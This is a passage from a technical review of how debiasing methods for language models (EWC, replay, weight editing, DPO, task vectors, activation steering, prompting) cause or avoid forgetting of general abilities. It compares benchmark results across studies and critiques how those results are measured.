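A substitute for the original data can therefore be good enough to estimate how important each weight is. However, the evidence is weakened by the fact that MMLU was also one of the seven benchmarks. The team also did not compare EWC with replay or with a penalty applied equally to all weights, so some of the benefit may come from limiting how much the weights change.

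Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, are more pessimistic about penalties. They analysed a one-layer model and concluded that a penalty slows forgetting but does not change how much the model eventually forgets. To preserve what the model associates with a name, EWC would have to mark all the weights behind those associations as important, which they consider unrealistic for a model that stores many facts. Strictly, any penalty shifts the minimum, as the two-weight example shows, but the shift is negligible if F is close to zero.

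They tested the prediction by training language models on invented biographies and then on biographies of new people. EWC delayed the loss of the old facts, but by the end the models had forgotten as much as models trained without it. The Lithuanian experiment measured benchmark performance rather than recall of individual facts, which may be why its results look better. If so, a penalty might protect a debiased model's grammar better than its knowledge of facts such as people's birthplaces.

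### Replay and how much of it is enough

Replay puts the old loss itself back into training. If a fraction p of the training text comes from the original corpus, the model minimizes

(1 − p) × L_new + p × L_old

In the two-weight example, replay that makes up a fraction p of the training data is equivalent to EWC with λ = p/(1 − p), so 1% replay reaches the same solution as a penalty of about 0.01, and just as slowly. The two methods differ in a real network because EWC relies on an approximation that gets worse as the weights move away from their old values, while replay measures the old loss directly on a sample of text.

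Bethune and colleagues found that 1% of original text in the mix was enough to prevent most forgetting, with little effect on how well their models learned the new text. Their full formula is

rise in old loss = A × D^β / ((1 + B × p) × N)^α + E

Replay therefore has the same effect on forgetting as making the model larger, and B sets the strength of that effect. In the earlier example of a model with 109 million weights trained on 3 million new tokens, 1% replay lowers the predicted rise from 0.37 to 0.07 for mathematics exercises, but only from 0.11 to 0.08 for Wikipedia. Most of the remaining rise is the constant E, which replay does not reduce. By this formula, replay would help a Wikipedia-based debiasing run less than it helps training on unfamiliar text.

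Replaying 1% is not always enough. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained models of 4 to 35 billion weights on legal or German text. Even with 10% replay, legal training raised a 12-billion-weight Nemotron model's loss on general text by 0.125. The table gives the increases for three other models.

| Model | No replay | 32% replay | Adaptive replay |
|---|---|---|---|
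| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.419 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| Nemotron-30B | 0.437 | 0.130 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.483 | 0.027 | 0.024 |

These rises without replay amount to a 52 to 62% increase in perplexity, so size alone did not protect the models. The adaptive method fills each batch with the highest-scoring passages from a pool of old and new text. It scores an old passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since the start of training, and a new passage by how far the loss still is from that of a model trained fully on the new text. Replay started at zero, because the model had forgotten nothing yet, and reached 19 to 32% of the text late in training. On the legal text, the method cut the 12-billion-weight model's forgetting from 0.125 to 0.071, while the model learned as much as with 10% replay.

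The two studies probably disagree because their training differed. Bethune and colleagues used at most 30 million new tokens and stopped when the model did best on unseen new text, while Thede and colleagues trained for as long as a run without replay took to converge. The profession corpus on which Fatemi and colleagues trained RoBERTa had roughly a billion words, so the 1% figure may not apply to it. Some developers use far more replay. *DACP* (2025), which adapts a model to summarizing phone conversations, uses replay for half of its 50 billion further training tokens.

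Forgetting depends on the variety of the replayed text as well as the amount. In the biography experiments, Wang and colleagues found less forgetting when they replayed one biography for every person in the earlier training data than when they replayed two for half of those people.

### When the original text is missing

A language model can generate its own replay text. Marek and colleagues pre-trained a model of 205 million parameters on educational web pages, then trained it further on mathematics. Replaying text the model had generated before the second phase prevented forgetting about as well as replaying the real pages. They got still better results by penalizing changes in the model's word probabilities on the replayed text instead of training on that text in the ordinary way. With a low-rank adapter and no replay, the model learned less and forgot more than with ordinary training,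 which is further evidence that training few parameters does not by itself prevent forgetting.

They also trained the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They generated replay text by giving the original model only the marker that opens a document and letting it continue. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on this text almost eliminated the drop in performance on three tests of general knowledge. With the penalty, text from another model's training set was an equally good substitute. But when they trained the model on the substitute text with ordinary word prediction, it forgot more than with no replay, perhaps because it was learning a second new collection of text. Thede and colleagues also used substitute text with ordinary word prediction, but their method reduced by 60% the performance drop on benchmark tasks that Qwen3.5-9B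 showed after legal training.

Text that a model generates for replay does not always cover the facts the model has learned. Wang and colleagues prompted their model with snippets of the new biographies and used its continuations as replay. When this text made up half the mix and the snippets were chosen at random, the model gave the right first word for only 19% of the old facts. Choosing the snippets that received most attention inside the model raised the figure to 56%, compared with 94% on the new facts. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes combining two kinds of replay, the base model's original post-training data and text that the base model generated.

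Access to the original training data is a smaller problem for the older models in this field. BERT and RoBERTa fill in blanks and do not readily write whole passages, so they are poorly suited to generating their own text for replay. But both were trained partly on Wikipedia, which is public. The earlier attempt to protect BERT from forgetting used gender-free news instead of Wikipedia.

The more awkward problem is that the original text brings back the stereotype. Suppose that 10% of the training sentences are replayed, and that sentences about nurses are equally common in the replayed text and the debiasing corpus. If "she" fills 90% of the blanks in the original text and 50% in the debiasing corpus, the best overall prediction gives "she" a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The effect is much smaller if the debiasing corpus consists of profession sentences and the replayed text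 seldom mentions nurses. A developer could also drop replayed sentences that contain gendered words, or swap the gendered words in them. Webster and colleagues ran two-sided CDA on the whole of Wikipedia, which already includes a kind of replay because it keeps the sentences that mention no gender. None of the replay studies above measured stereotypes.

### Ten edited examples

Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, reduced the debiasing corpus to as few as ten examples. They used BERT to find the passages in WikiText-2 where its confidence in male and female words differed most. They replaced the gendered words with neutral ones such as "they", or with phrases such as "he or she", and trained BERT to predict only the replacements.

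| BERT | Examples | Stereotype score | LM score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 60.28 | 84.17 | 57.25 |
| "He or she" | 10 | 59.44 | 80.31 | 54.58 |
| "He or she" | 100 | 58.04 | 78.68 | 54.46 |
| "They" | 10 | 60.34 | 83.96 | 55.54 |
| "They" | 100 | 60.81 | 83.59 | 56.49 |
| CDA | 100 | 60.02 | 83.47 | 56.11 |

Ten examples with "he or she" lowered BERT's LM score by 3.9 points and improved its stereotype score by only 0.8, though the team describes the loss of language ability as minimal. Meade and colleagues' CDA run, on about a million sequences, lowered BERT's LM score by 1.1 points and improved the stereotype score by 0.7. The gain on CrowS-Pairs amounts to about seven of its 262 gender pairs. Neutral words did little harm but had little effect.

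Training on a small corpus can still change the weights substantially. Thakur and colleagues made 30 passes over the examples at a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times the rate in Fatemi and colleagues' long RoBERTa run. They attribute the fall in LM score to the odd sentences that the phrases produce, but the learning rate is an equally plausible cause. They did not test a lower one.

The three published sample outputs also leave some doubt about the debiasing. In each, the original BERT fills the blank with a female word and the debiased BERT fills it with a male one, as in "Being a father is not easy". A balanced model would have no strong preference, but the single most likely word can't show whether the debiased BERT has one.

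Beyond the bias tests, the team measured only the LM score. They ran no GLUE tasks and acknowledge that they make no claim about later tasks. They cite Meade and colleagues as a reason to expect little damage, but that study used a different procedure, and one of its four models, ALBERT, was badly damaged.

### Debiasing during task fine-tuning

Another way to avoid a second phase is to debias the model while it learns its final task. In *Gender-tuning* (Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the program blanks out the gendered words in each training example and the model fills them in. The model then has to classify the altered example correctly. Training minimizes

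α × (loss on the blanks) + (1 − α) × (loss on the task)

where α sets the balance between the two. The table compares this with ordinary fine-tuning. The bias figure is the average size of the association between gender and topics such as family, science and art on SEAT, and zero is ideal.

| Model and task | Task score, ordinary | Task score, Gender-tuning | Bias, ordinary | Bias, Gender-tuning |
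|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 91.97 | 92.10 | 0.291 | 0.176 |
| BERT, CoLA | 56.51 | 56.60 | 0.181 | 0.096 |
| BERT, QNLI | 91.30 | 91.32 | 0.365 | 0.091 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 93.57 | 93.69 | 0.630 | 0.461 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 57.35 | 58.54 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| RoBERTa, QNLI | 92.03 | 92.09 | 0.350 | 0.230 |

The CoLA result is the most reassuring, because CoLA scores fell most in the RoBERTa run on profession sentences. (The team calls the CoLA scores accuracies, but they are presumably Matthews correlations, because always giving the more common answer would be 69% accurate.) The team reports no RTE result or GLUE average. Five of the six gains in task score are at most 0.13 points, too small to support the claim that the method improves performance.

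The bias result is less secure. The model fills the blanks itself, so it can repeat its own stereotypes. In a sample of 300 examples, it restored the same word in 29%, chose another word of the same gender in 7%, and switched to the opposite gender in 17%. In most of the rest, it used a neutral word. The team argues that the joint loss stops the model from learning from the unchanged examples. Some of the associations measured by SEAT also increased, which the averages don't show. For BERT on SST-2, the association between gendered terms and mathematics or art rose from 0.21 to 0.39.

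One of the team's control experiments restored the separate phase, so the model learned to fill in blanks in the task's own text before it learned the task. BERT's CoLA score was again almost unchanged, at 56.32, but its bias figure tripled to 0.551. RoBERTa's CoLA score rose to 62.11, almost five points above ordinary fine-tuning. A separate phase therefore need not harm CoLA scores when it uses CoLA's own sentences, although RoBERTa's large jump also suggests that the scores are noisy.

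Gender-tuning produces a model for one task, so the developer must repeat the debiasing for each new task. It therefore does not address how to debias a general model without damaging it.

### Removing the noise from a finished update

A developer who already has a damaged model can try to repair it. Abro and Tahir (2026), in *Spectral Unforgetting*, propose a method called DG-Hard that needs only the weights from before and after the further training. For each weight matrix, the program does the following:

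1. It subtracts the old matrix from the new one to get the update Δ.
2. It splits Δ into a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value.
3. It estimates from the median strength how strong a pattern random noise could produce, and sets a cut-off slightly above that. For a square matrix, the cut-off is about 2.86 times the median.
4. It deletes the patterns below the cut-off and adds the rest back to the old matrix.

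The idea is that the strong patterns hold what the model learned for the new task, while the weak ones are noise accumulated over thousands of training steps. The new task's training objective doesn't penalize this noise, even if it harms other abilities.

Abro and Tahir trained all the weights of Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks, including RTE, and tested the 14 resulting models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least that much. On average, the repair method DG-Hard recovered 81% of each loss and kept 73% of each incidental gain. In the worst case, training on medical questions cut Qwen's score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%, and DG-Hard brought it back to about 82%.

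Averaging the old and new weights, a much simpler method, recovered 76% of the losses but kept only 56% of the gains. It beat DG-Hard on four of the seven Llama models. Since any step back towards the old weights undoes some forgetting, the recovery is weak evidence that the damage was noise. Peng and colleagues found that training moves image classifiers disproportionately in the most harmful directions, which also suggests that some of the damage lies in the strong patterns.

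The repaired models kept 97% of their accuracy on the task they were trained for, but this measure can overstate how much of the training's benefit survives. If a model scored 80 before training and 84 after it, undoing the training completely would still count as 95% retention. For debiasing, it would be more useful to measure how much of the change in stereotype score survives. Abro and Tahir did not test debiased models. In their safety tests, the repair also reversed some improvements, which is a reason for caution. Qwen's rate of refusing harmful requests rose from 95.0% to 99.5% after the medical training, then fell to 91.5% after the repair. If debiasing works through many weak changes spread across the weights, DG-Hard would delete those changes too.

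### Adding a correction that switches on and off

*HyperRepair*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), leaves the trained weights alone and adds a small side network, about 0.13% of the model's size. The side network reads the model's internal values and computes a correction just before the model chooses its next word:

repaired values = original values + λ(x) × correction

Here λ(x) is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt x. It should be close to 1 for general questions and close to 0 for prompts from the field the model was specialized for, so that the model keeps its specialized behaviour.

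The team first trained side networks for nine specialized models built from the same base model. They then trained another network to produce a side network for a new model in one step, without further training. This network's input is the average difference between the new model's internal values and the base model's on 150 general prompts.

They tested the repair on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, specialized with low-rank adapters. In the main comparison, the repaired models reached 93.4% of the base models' average score on 15 general benchmarks and kept 99.5% of their specialized performance. The unrepaired models already reached about 82% of the base models' general score, so the repair added only about 11 percentage points. By the published scores, it recovered roughly 78% of the loss for Qwen and 50% for Llama. Some of that may be new learning instead of recovery, since the side networks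 train on labelled general questions and the repaired models beat the base model on several benchmarks.

One of the 12 specialized datasets, HateXplain, concerns hate speech, but Tang and colleagues did not repair a debiased model or measure stereotypes. The gate suits debiasing poorly because a debiased model should keep its new behaviour on any prompt that mentions a person, not only within one specialized field such as legal contracts. Most of those prompts are general, so the gate turns the correction on, and the correction is trained to answer general questions accurately, with no penalty for restoring a stereotype.

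## Debiasing larger chat models, and tests that look beyond GLUE

A chat model is a pre-trained language model trained further to follow instructions. It answers questions directly, so researchers can test it without task fine-tuning, and they can try to debias it by asking it to be fair. Some newer debiasing methods change the model's weights and others don't. Either kind can lower a benchmark score, but only a method that changes weights can cause forgetting.

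| Method | What it does | Changes weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | trains the model to write unbiased replies | yes |
| Preference training | trains the model to favour an unbiased reply over a biased one | yes |
| Task vector | subtracts the effect of training on biased replies | yes |
| Weight editing | alters selected weight matrices | yes |
| Activation steering | alters internal values while the model runs | no |
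| Prompting | adds instructions to the input | no |

To save memory, developers often use low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for the first two methods. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to each matrix. The corrected model can still forget, as models with adapters did, but removing the correction restores the original model.

### Preference training and task vectors

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared four training methods against four prompting methods. Most of the training data came from the part of StereoSet in which each option is a whole sentence. For example, supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to follow "The physicist was getting ready to go to work" with "She is a young woman with perfect vision".

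For preference training they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which also shows the model the stereotyped reply, "He is an older white male with glasses". In its standard form, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β × [ log(p(good) / p₀(good)) − log(p(bad) / p₀(bad)) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives a reply, p₀ is the original model's probability, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant. The loss falls when the unbiased reply gains more probability, relative to the original model, than the biased reply does. A third method, Safe RLHF, rewards replies that one scoring model rates as helpful and penalizes those that another rates as harmful.

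The task-vector method works in the opposite direction:

1. Fine-tune the original model, with weights w, to give biased replies.
2. Subtract w from the new weights to get the task vector τ.
3. Use w − τ as the debiased model.

(The paper's description of the training data lists the unbiased replies for this method too. That would make the method increase bias, so it is probably a slip.)

The team then tested general ability on BoolQ, in which the model answers yes-or-no questions, and COPA, in which it picks the more plausible of two causes or effects. The table gives the original accuracy and the change in percentage points.

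| Model and test | Original | Supervised | DPO | Safe RLHF | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, BoolQ | 85.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 | −2.0 | −22.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, COPA | 94 | 0 | −1 | +3 | −34 |
| Mistral-7B, BoolQ | 82.0 | 0.0 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −11.0 |
| Mistral-7B, COPA | 95 | 0 | 0 | +1 | −34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 85.1 | 0.0 | +0.3 | +2.1 | −14.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, COPA | 93 | +1 | +1 | 0 | −13 |
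| DeepSeek-7B, BoolQ | 82.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 | −11.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B, COPA | 94 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −15 |

On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the original models scored about 0.3. The task vector lowered this by between 0.06 and 0.20, and no other method lowered it by more than 0.03. The COPA scores are all whole numbers, which suggests a test of 100 questions, so changes of one or two points are too small to be meaningful.

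Supervised fine-tuning did little harm and little debiasing. The team measured bias with BBQ questions whose context doesn't give the answer. In one, a jogger and a wheelchair user share an office, and the model is asked which of them is productive. The bias-free score is the percentage of replies that go against the stereotype or decline to choose. Supervised fine-tuning changed this score by less than half a point in three of the four models and lowered it by 7.6 points in DeepSeek. DPO raised it by 5 to 7 points in three models and lowered it slightly in Qwen. The task vector, which did the most damage, also raised the score most, by 9 to 40 points.

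Much of the task vector's gain came from the models answering "unknown" more often. Xu and colleagues also report a version of the score that gives "unknown" answers half credit, so the share of these answers is twice the difference between the two versions. By this calculation, the share rose from 18% to 90% in DeepSeek and from 25% to 72% in Llama. "Unknown" is the right answer to these questions, but the team left out the BBQ questions whose context gives the answer. The score therefore can't be used to distinguish fairness from a general reluctance to answer. Such reluctance might also explain part of the loss on BoolQ and COPA.

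The quadratic approximation from the earlier analysis of forgetting suggests another cause. Under this approximation, the old loss rises equally whether the weights move by d or by −d, so subtracting the effect of biased training should damage general abilities about as much as the biased training did. Subtracting half of τ would do only a quarter of the damage.

However, the comparison between methods isn't fair, because the team used LoRA for supervised fine-tuning and DPO but updated every weight to compute the task vector. The larger loss may come from the subtraction, from training all the weights, or from both. Testing the biased model before the subtraction would help separate these causes.

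### Training towards a chosen gender split

Another method trains the model directly on the probabilities it should give. *LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (Shrestha and Srinivasan, 2025) sets two alternative targets for the shares of men and women in each of 225 professions. One is an equal split. The other is the actual split in US labour statistics, such as 92% women among dental assistants, for uses in which a model should reflect the facts.

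They filled templates such as "My sister works as a conductor" with gendered words and professions, and computed each model's gender split for each profession. They then trained each model to reduce the KL divergence between the target split and its own. When the target was the actual split, they adjusted the weight of each group of professions so that the group furthest from its target did not dominate. They also trained the models on ordinary word prediction on the template sentences, to protect their language ability.

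In the table, loss is the average word-prediction loss on Wikipedia text, and the GLUE scores are multiplied by 100. Each debiased figure is an average over five debiased models.

| Model and target | Distance from target removed | Loss | CoLA | RTE | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, original | | 0.438 | 56 | 62 | 82 |
| equal split | 99.5% | 0.449 | 56 | 65 | 82 |
| actual split | 66.9% | 0.469 | 56 | 64 | 82 |
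| BERT-large, original | | 0.888 | 61 | 71 | 84 |
| equal split | 99.4% | 0.993 | 59 | 71 | 84 |
| actual split | 64.6% | 1.080 | 61 | 73 | 84 |

This is good evidence that debiasing by training all the weights need not damage GLUE scores, because the tests include CoLA and RTE, the two tasks on which RoBERTa lost most. The team trained on 146 professions in batches of five, with three passes for the equal split. That is about 90 updates if they updated the weights once per batch, compared with thousands in the runs on gender-swapped Wikipedia. Training with a loss that directly targets the gender split apparently takes far fewer steps than training on swapped sentences.

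The debiasing is narrower than it appears from the figures. The team tested on new professions and new templates, but the test sentences were still short and linked a person to a job. They acknowledge that more varied sentences would be a harder test.

Word prediction worsened more than GLUE performance. Without the added word-prediction term, training BERT-large towards the actual split raised its word-prediction loss from 0.888 to 1.357. With the term, the loss rose only to 1.080, and the model ended closer to its target. The team suggests that a larger outside corpus would protect the model better than template sentences. Training on that corpus would be a form of replay.

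An earlier method, AttenD, shows the most extreme gap between the two measures. It equalizes the attention a model pays to words such as "he" and "she". When Shrestha and Srinivasan applied it to BERT-base, the word-prediction loss rose from about 0.4 to 10.8. A model that gave every entry in a vocabulary of 30,000 the same probability would have a loss of 10.3, so BERT had become worse at predicting words than a model that treated them all as equally likely. Yet AttenD's creators had reported that GLUE scores were largely preserved. They used different training data, so the two results may describe different models. But task fine-tuning replaces the layer that predicts words, so a model could do well on GLUE even if that layer no longer worked.

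The team also trained two Llama chat models with LoRA. By the team's measure, both models already split every profession almost equally between men and women, so the team trained them only towards the actual split. This moved them towards real gender differences between jobs, which is the reverse of what most of this field means by debiasing. The models' apparent balance is also doubtful, because the measure compares the loss on whole sentences that differ in one gendered word. If that loss is averaged over all the words, even a strong preference for "he" or "she" would look small.

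| Test | Llama-3.2-3B, before and after | Llama-3.1-8B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from actual split | 0.123, 0.057 | 0.118, 0.051 |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia text | 16.9, 17.4 | 12.5, 12.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 60, 60 | 66, 66 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 52, 53 | 59, 59 |
| GLUE average | 58, 58 | 57, 57 |
| CoLA | 3, 3 | 6, 7 |
| QNLI | 54, 53 | 51, 51 |

Here the GLUE average is almost no evidence that the chat models kept their abilities. The team tested them without task fine-tuning, and on CoLA and QNLI they were already guessing before debiasing, so those scores could hardly fall. MMLU, HellaSwag and perplexity are more informative, and they show little or no damage. By contrast, much heavier training on news text had doubled the perplexity of the smaller Llama-3.2-1B.

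### Editing selected weights

Weight editing tries to limit the damage by changing only the parts of a model that carry the stereotype. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, did this for the first LLaMA models with a method called DAMA. They first added noise to the word for a profession, then restored the original internal values one layer at a time to see where the stereotype came back. This pointed to the feed-forward layers in the middle and upper part of the model. (Feed-forward layers process each token separately, between the attention steps.)

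DAMA then replaces the output matrix W of each chosen layer with

(I − P) × W

where P picks out the directions that connect professions with gendered pronouns. The edited layer can no longer write anything in those directions. In the smallest model, the team removed 256 directions from each of about nine layers. The method needs no further training of the model, but it permanently removes whatever else those layers expressed in the same directions.

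To measure the effect, the team fitted the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" to two ratings of each profession:

gap = a × stereotype + f × meaning + b

The coefficient a measures how much the model relies on stereotypes, such as the association of "lifeguard" with men. The coefficient f measures how much it relies on gender that is part of a word's meaning. Debiasing should reduce a and leave f unchanged. Each pair in the table gives the values before and after DAMA.

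| LLaMA size | Stereotype effect (a) | Meaning effect (f) | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.235, −0.005 | 0.320, 0.038 | 26.1, 28.9 | 69.1, 68.3 | 57.2, 56.2 |
| 13B | 0.270, 0.148 | 0.351, 0.222 | 19.8, 21.0 | 70.6, 70.3 | 55.4, 56.2 |
| 30B | 0.265, 0.105 | 0.343, 0.172 | 20.5, 19.6 | 72.9, 71.6 | 59.2, 58.2 |
| 65B | 0.249, 0.185 | 0.316, 0.251 | 19.5, 20.1 | 73.9, 67.7 | 59.6, 57.2 |

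In the 7B model, DAMA removed the stereotype effect completely, but it also removed 88% of the meaning effect. The model lost some legitimate knowledge of words, a loss that neither ARC-Easy (school science questions) nor OpenBookQA (science and common knowledge) would reveal.

Limisiewicz and colleagues describe performance on downstream tasks as almost unaffected. That description is reasonable for the three smaller models, but the largest lost 6.2 points on ARC-Easy, or nearly 150 of the test's 2,376 questions. Its perplexity rose by only 3%, so the two measures again give different results. The team searched only roughly for the best settings at each model size, so a better choice of layers might have avoided this loss.

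The team also fine-tuned the 7B model with LoRA to predict randomly chosen pronouns after biased prompts. The model's perplexity rose to 51.1, and its OpenBookQA score fell to 45.6. But LoRA lowered the StereoSet gender score from 71.9 to 62.9, while DAMA lowered it only to 69.3. Comparing the two methods at the same stereotype score would show more clearly whether DAMA harms performance less.

### Changing neurons while the model runs

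Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, strengthen neurons that seem to help a model recognize bias, without changing the model's weights. Their method, KnowBias, starts with simple questions such as "Do you think that race influences problem-solving skills?", where the expected answer is "No". For each neuron, it estimates how much raising the neuron's value from zero to its normal level changes the probability of the expected answer. It then selects the neurons that matter for many questions and multiplies their values by a constant whenever the model runs. The method worked with as few as 45 questions.

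The team compared KnowBias with seven other methods on four tests of reasoning and general knowledge. The table gives the average accuracy across the four tests for some of these methods. BiasEdit uses small additional networks to compute changes to the weights. BiasAware PEFT trains a small set of parameters. LFTF locates the part of the model most responsible for bias and then fine-tunes it. Self-Debiasing prompts the model to reconsider its answer.

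| Method | Changes weights? | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 58.5 | 87.0 | 66.6 |
| BiasEdit, gender | yes | 32.2 | 58.2 | 50.0 |
| BiasAware PEFT, gender | yes | 42.4 | 65.9 | 46.7 |
| LFTF | yes | 58.7 | 87.0 | 66.5 |
| Self-Debiasing | no | 49.9 | 74.4 | 55.0 |
| KnowBias | no | 60.0 | 84.6 | 63.7 |

LFTF did not lower general performance, but it hardly changed measured bias. In the 8B Llama model, its combined StereoSet score for gender on whole-sentence items went from 0.5405 to 0.5401, and its CrowS-Pairs score did not change. KnowBias lowered general performance by 2 to 3 points in two of the models, and it ranked first or second among the methods on most of the team's summaries of bias. Its effects were uneven, though. In the same Llama model, it raised the combined gender score to 0.6176 but worsened the CrowS-Pairs score for religion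 from 0.5733 to 0.6213.

Some of the largest losses probably don't reflect missing knowledge alone. After BiasEdit, the smallest model scored 31% on a version of COPA, where guessing would get about half the questions right. It must often have failed to give a usable answer or preferred the wrong one. Scores also depend on how researchers ask the questions. The original 8B Llama model scored 71% on this version of COPA, compared with 94% in BiasFreeBench, so losses from the two studies aren't directly comparable.

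Self-Debiasing lowered the averages by 9 to 13 points without changing any weights. This drop can't be forgetting, because removing the extra instructions restores the model's original behavior.

### Damage to other categories of bias

Removing one stereotype can strengthen another. Chand and colleagues tested this on their ten models with four methods, of which only BiasEdit changes weights. One of the others adds a prompt that asks for fairness and gives examples. The remaining two, logit steering and activation patching, find a single direction v that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", and remove it from the internal values h:

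new h = h − (h · v) v

Logit steering does this in the next-to-last layer and activation patching in the last five. Both remove everything the model encodes in that direction, as DAMA's edit does, but developers can switch them off.

The team ran 160 experiments, each targeting gender, profession, race or religion, and measured all four categories each time. The combined StereoSet score for the targeted category improved significantly in only 33 experiments. Scores for untargeted categories got significantly worse in 151 of 480 measurements. When the target was profession, the combined score for profession fell by an average of 3.2 points. Averaged over all the methods, the LM score fell in seven of the ten models.

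BiasEdit lowered the stereotype score for its target in 72.5% of runs. Prompting did so in 45%, activation patching in 42.5% and logit steering in 35%. A method that moved the score up or down at random would succeed about half the time, so the other three methods show little sign of working as intended. BiasEdit's advantage is also uncertain, because the team trained it on StereoSet items. If the final test included the same items, its success rate is too high.

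The figures for religion are especially noisy because they come from only 78 items, so each item is worth 1.3 points. The largest changes in either direction occurred in this category. Religion may be unusually entangled with the other categories, as the team suggests, or it may just have too few questions.

### Fair instructions and cultural knowledge

A debiasing prompt can also stop a model from using knowledge it still has. *Bias Mitigation or Cultural Commonsense?* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with paired questions in Japanese. In one pair, Sato and Suzuki are a couple, and one of them is a man and the other a woman. If the model is told only that Suzuki was violent towards Sato, it should answer that it can't tell which of them is the woman. If it is told that Sato celebrated the festival Shichi-go-san at ages three and seven, it should infer that Sato is the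 woman, because boys celebrate at five.

The team tried four debiasing prompts on ten models. When a prompt reduced bias, accuracy on the cultural questions tended to fall too, by up to 75% of its original value. Accuracy on a test of general common sense changed little in most cases. Across all models and prompts, the rank correlation between the change in bias and the change in accuracy was 0.61 for the cultural questions and 0.03 for general common sense.

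Lost knowledge alone cannot explain the worst case, a 75% relative fall in accuracy on the cultural questions. The best original accuracy was 67%, so the model scored at most 17% after the fall, while guessing among the three options would give 33%. It must therefore have favoured a wrong option, most likely "unknown", which is always correct on the bias questions but rarely on the cultural ones.

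Yamamoto and colleagues then used LoRA to train a 70-billion-parameter Japanese model on BBQ questions about disability, nationality, physical appearance and religion, none of which are categories in their own test. Both bias and cultural accuracy fell. The model may have forgotten something, since training changed its effective weights. But prompts produced the same pattern without any training, so it is at least as likely that the model acquired a tendency to avoid drawing conclusions about people. Running the trained model with a prompt that encourages it to use cultural clues would help distinguish between these explanations.

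These results suggest that tests of general knowledge can miss losses in the abilities most closely related to the stereotype. Kaneko and colleagues made a similar point about GLUE items with gendered words. However, the Japanese test is narrow, since its 11,952 questions come from 132 templates and its cultural half covers only 66 topics.

### Counting the answers a model loses

An unchanged average can hide a large loss on one topic. Suppose that a debiased model answers 100 questions with four options each, and that its score is the same as before:

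| Questions | Right before | Right after | Right, then wrong | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 on grammar | 40 | 28 | 13 | 1 |
| 50 on occupations | 30 | 42 | 2 | 14 |
| All 100 | 70 | 70 | 15 | 15 |

The average stays at 70%, but accuracy on grammar falls from 80% to 56%. Even without the breakdown by topic, the last two columns show that 30 answers changed.

To correct such counts for guessing, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. If accuracy is a before training and b after it, the share of answers that guessing alone should turn from right to wrong is

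(1 − a) / (k − 1) × (1 − b)

The first part estimates how many answers were lucky guesses, and the second is the share of all answers that are wrong afterwards. In the invented example, this gives 0.3/3 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3 questions, so the model really lost 12. (In the team's own example, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, and they say that the correction reduces forgetting from 10% to about 6%. Their formula gives 8%.)

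The correction can be too small because it ignores that lucky guesses are more likely than other correct answers to be wrong the second time. In the example, a model with 70% accuracy knows 60 answers and guesses the other 40, getting 10 right. If it guesses those 10 again, it will get 7.5 of them wrong on average, not 3. That would leave about 7 or 8 real losses instead of 12. But a model that repeats its first guess will show fewer changes by chance. Asking each question several times before and after training would give a better estimate than either calculation.

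The team also reports the most that a model could have forgotten, which is the share of answers it truly knew at the start:

(k × a − 1) / (k − 1)

For the invented model this is 60%, so losing 12 answers would mean losing a fifth of what it had learned. The same measure shows why some benchmarks are useless for detecting forgetting. Llama scored 51% on QNLI, where each question has two options, so it could have forgotten at most 2% of the answers.

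When a model answers fewer questions correctly, it may have lost knowledge or stopped showing knowledge it still has. CapTrack, a set of tests for forgetting, addresses this by scoring competence, robustness and behaviour separately. A model that answers "unknown" to questions it could answer has changed its behaviour, and a different prompt may be enough to correct it. If the model still answers wrongly when a prompt encourages it to choose an answer, it has more likely lost competence, and the developer may need to use replay or return to the original weights.
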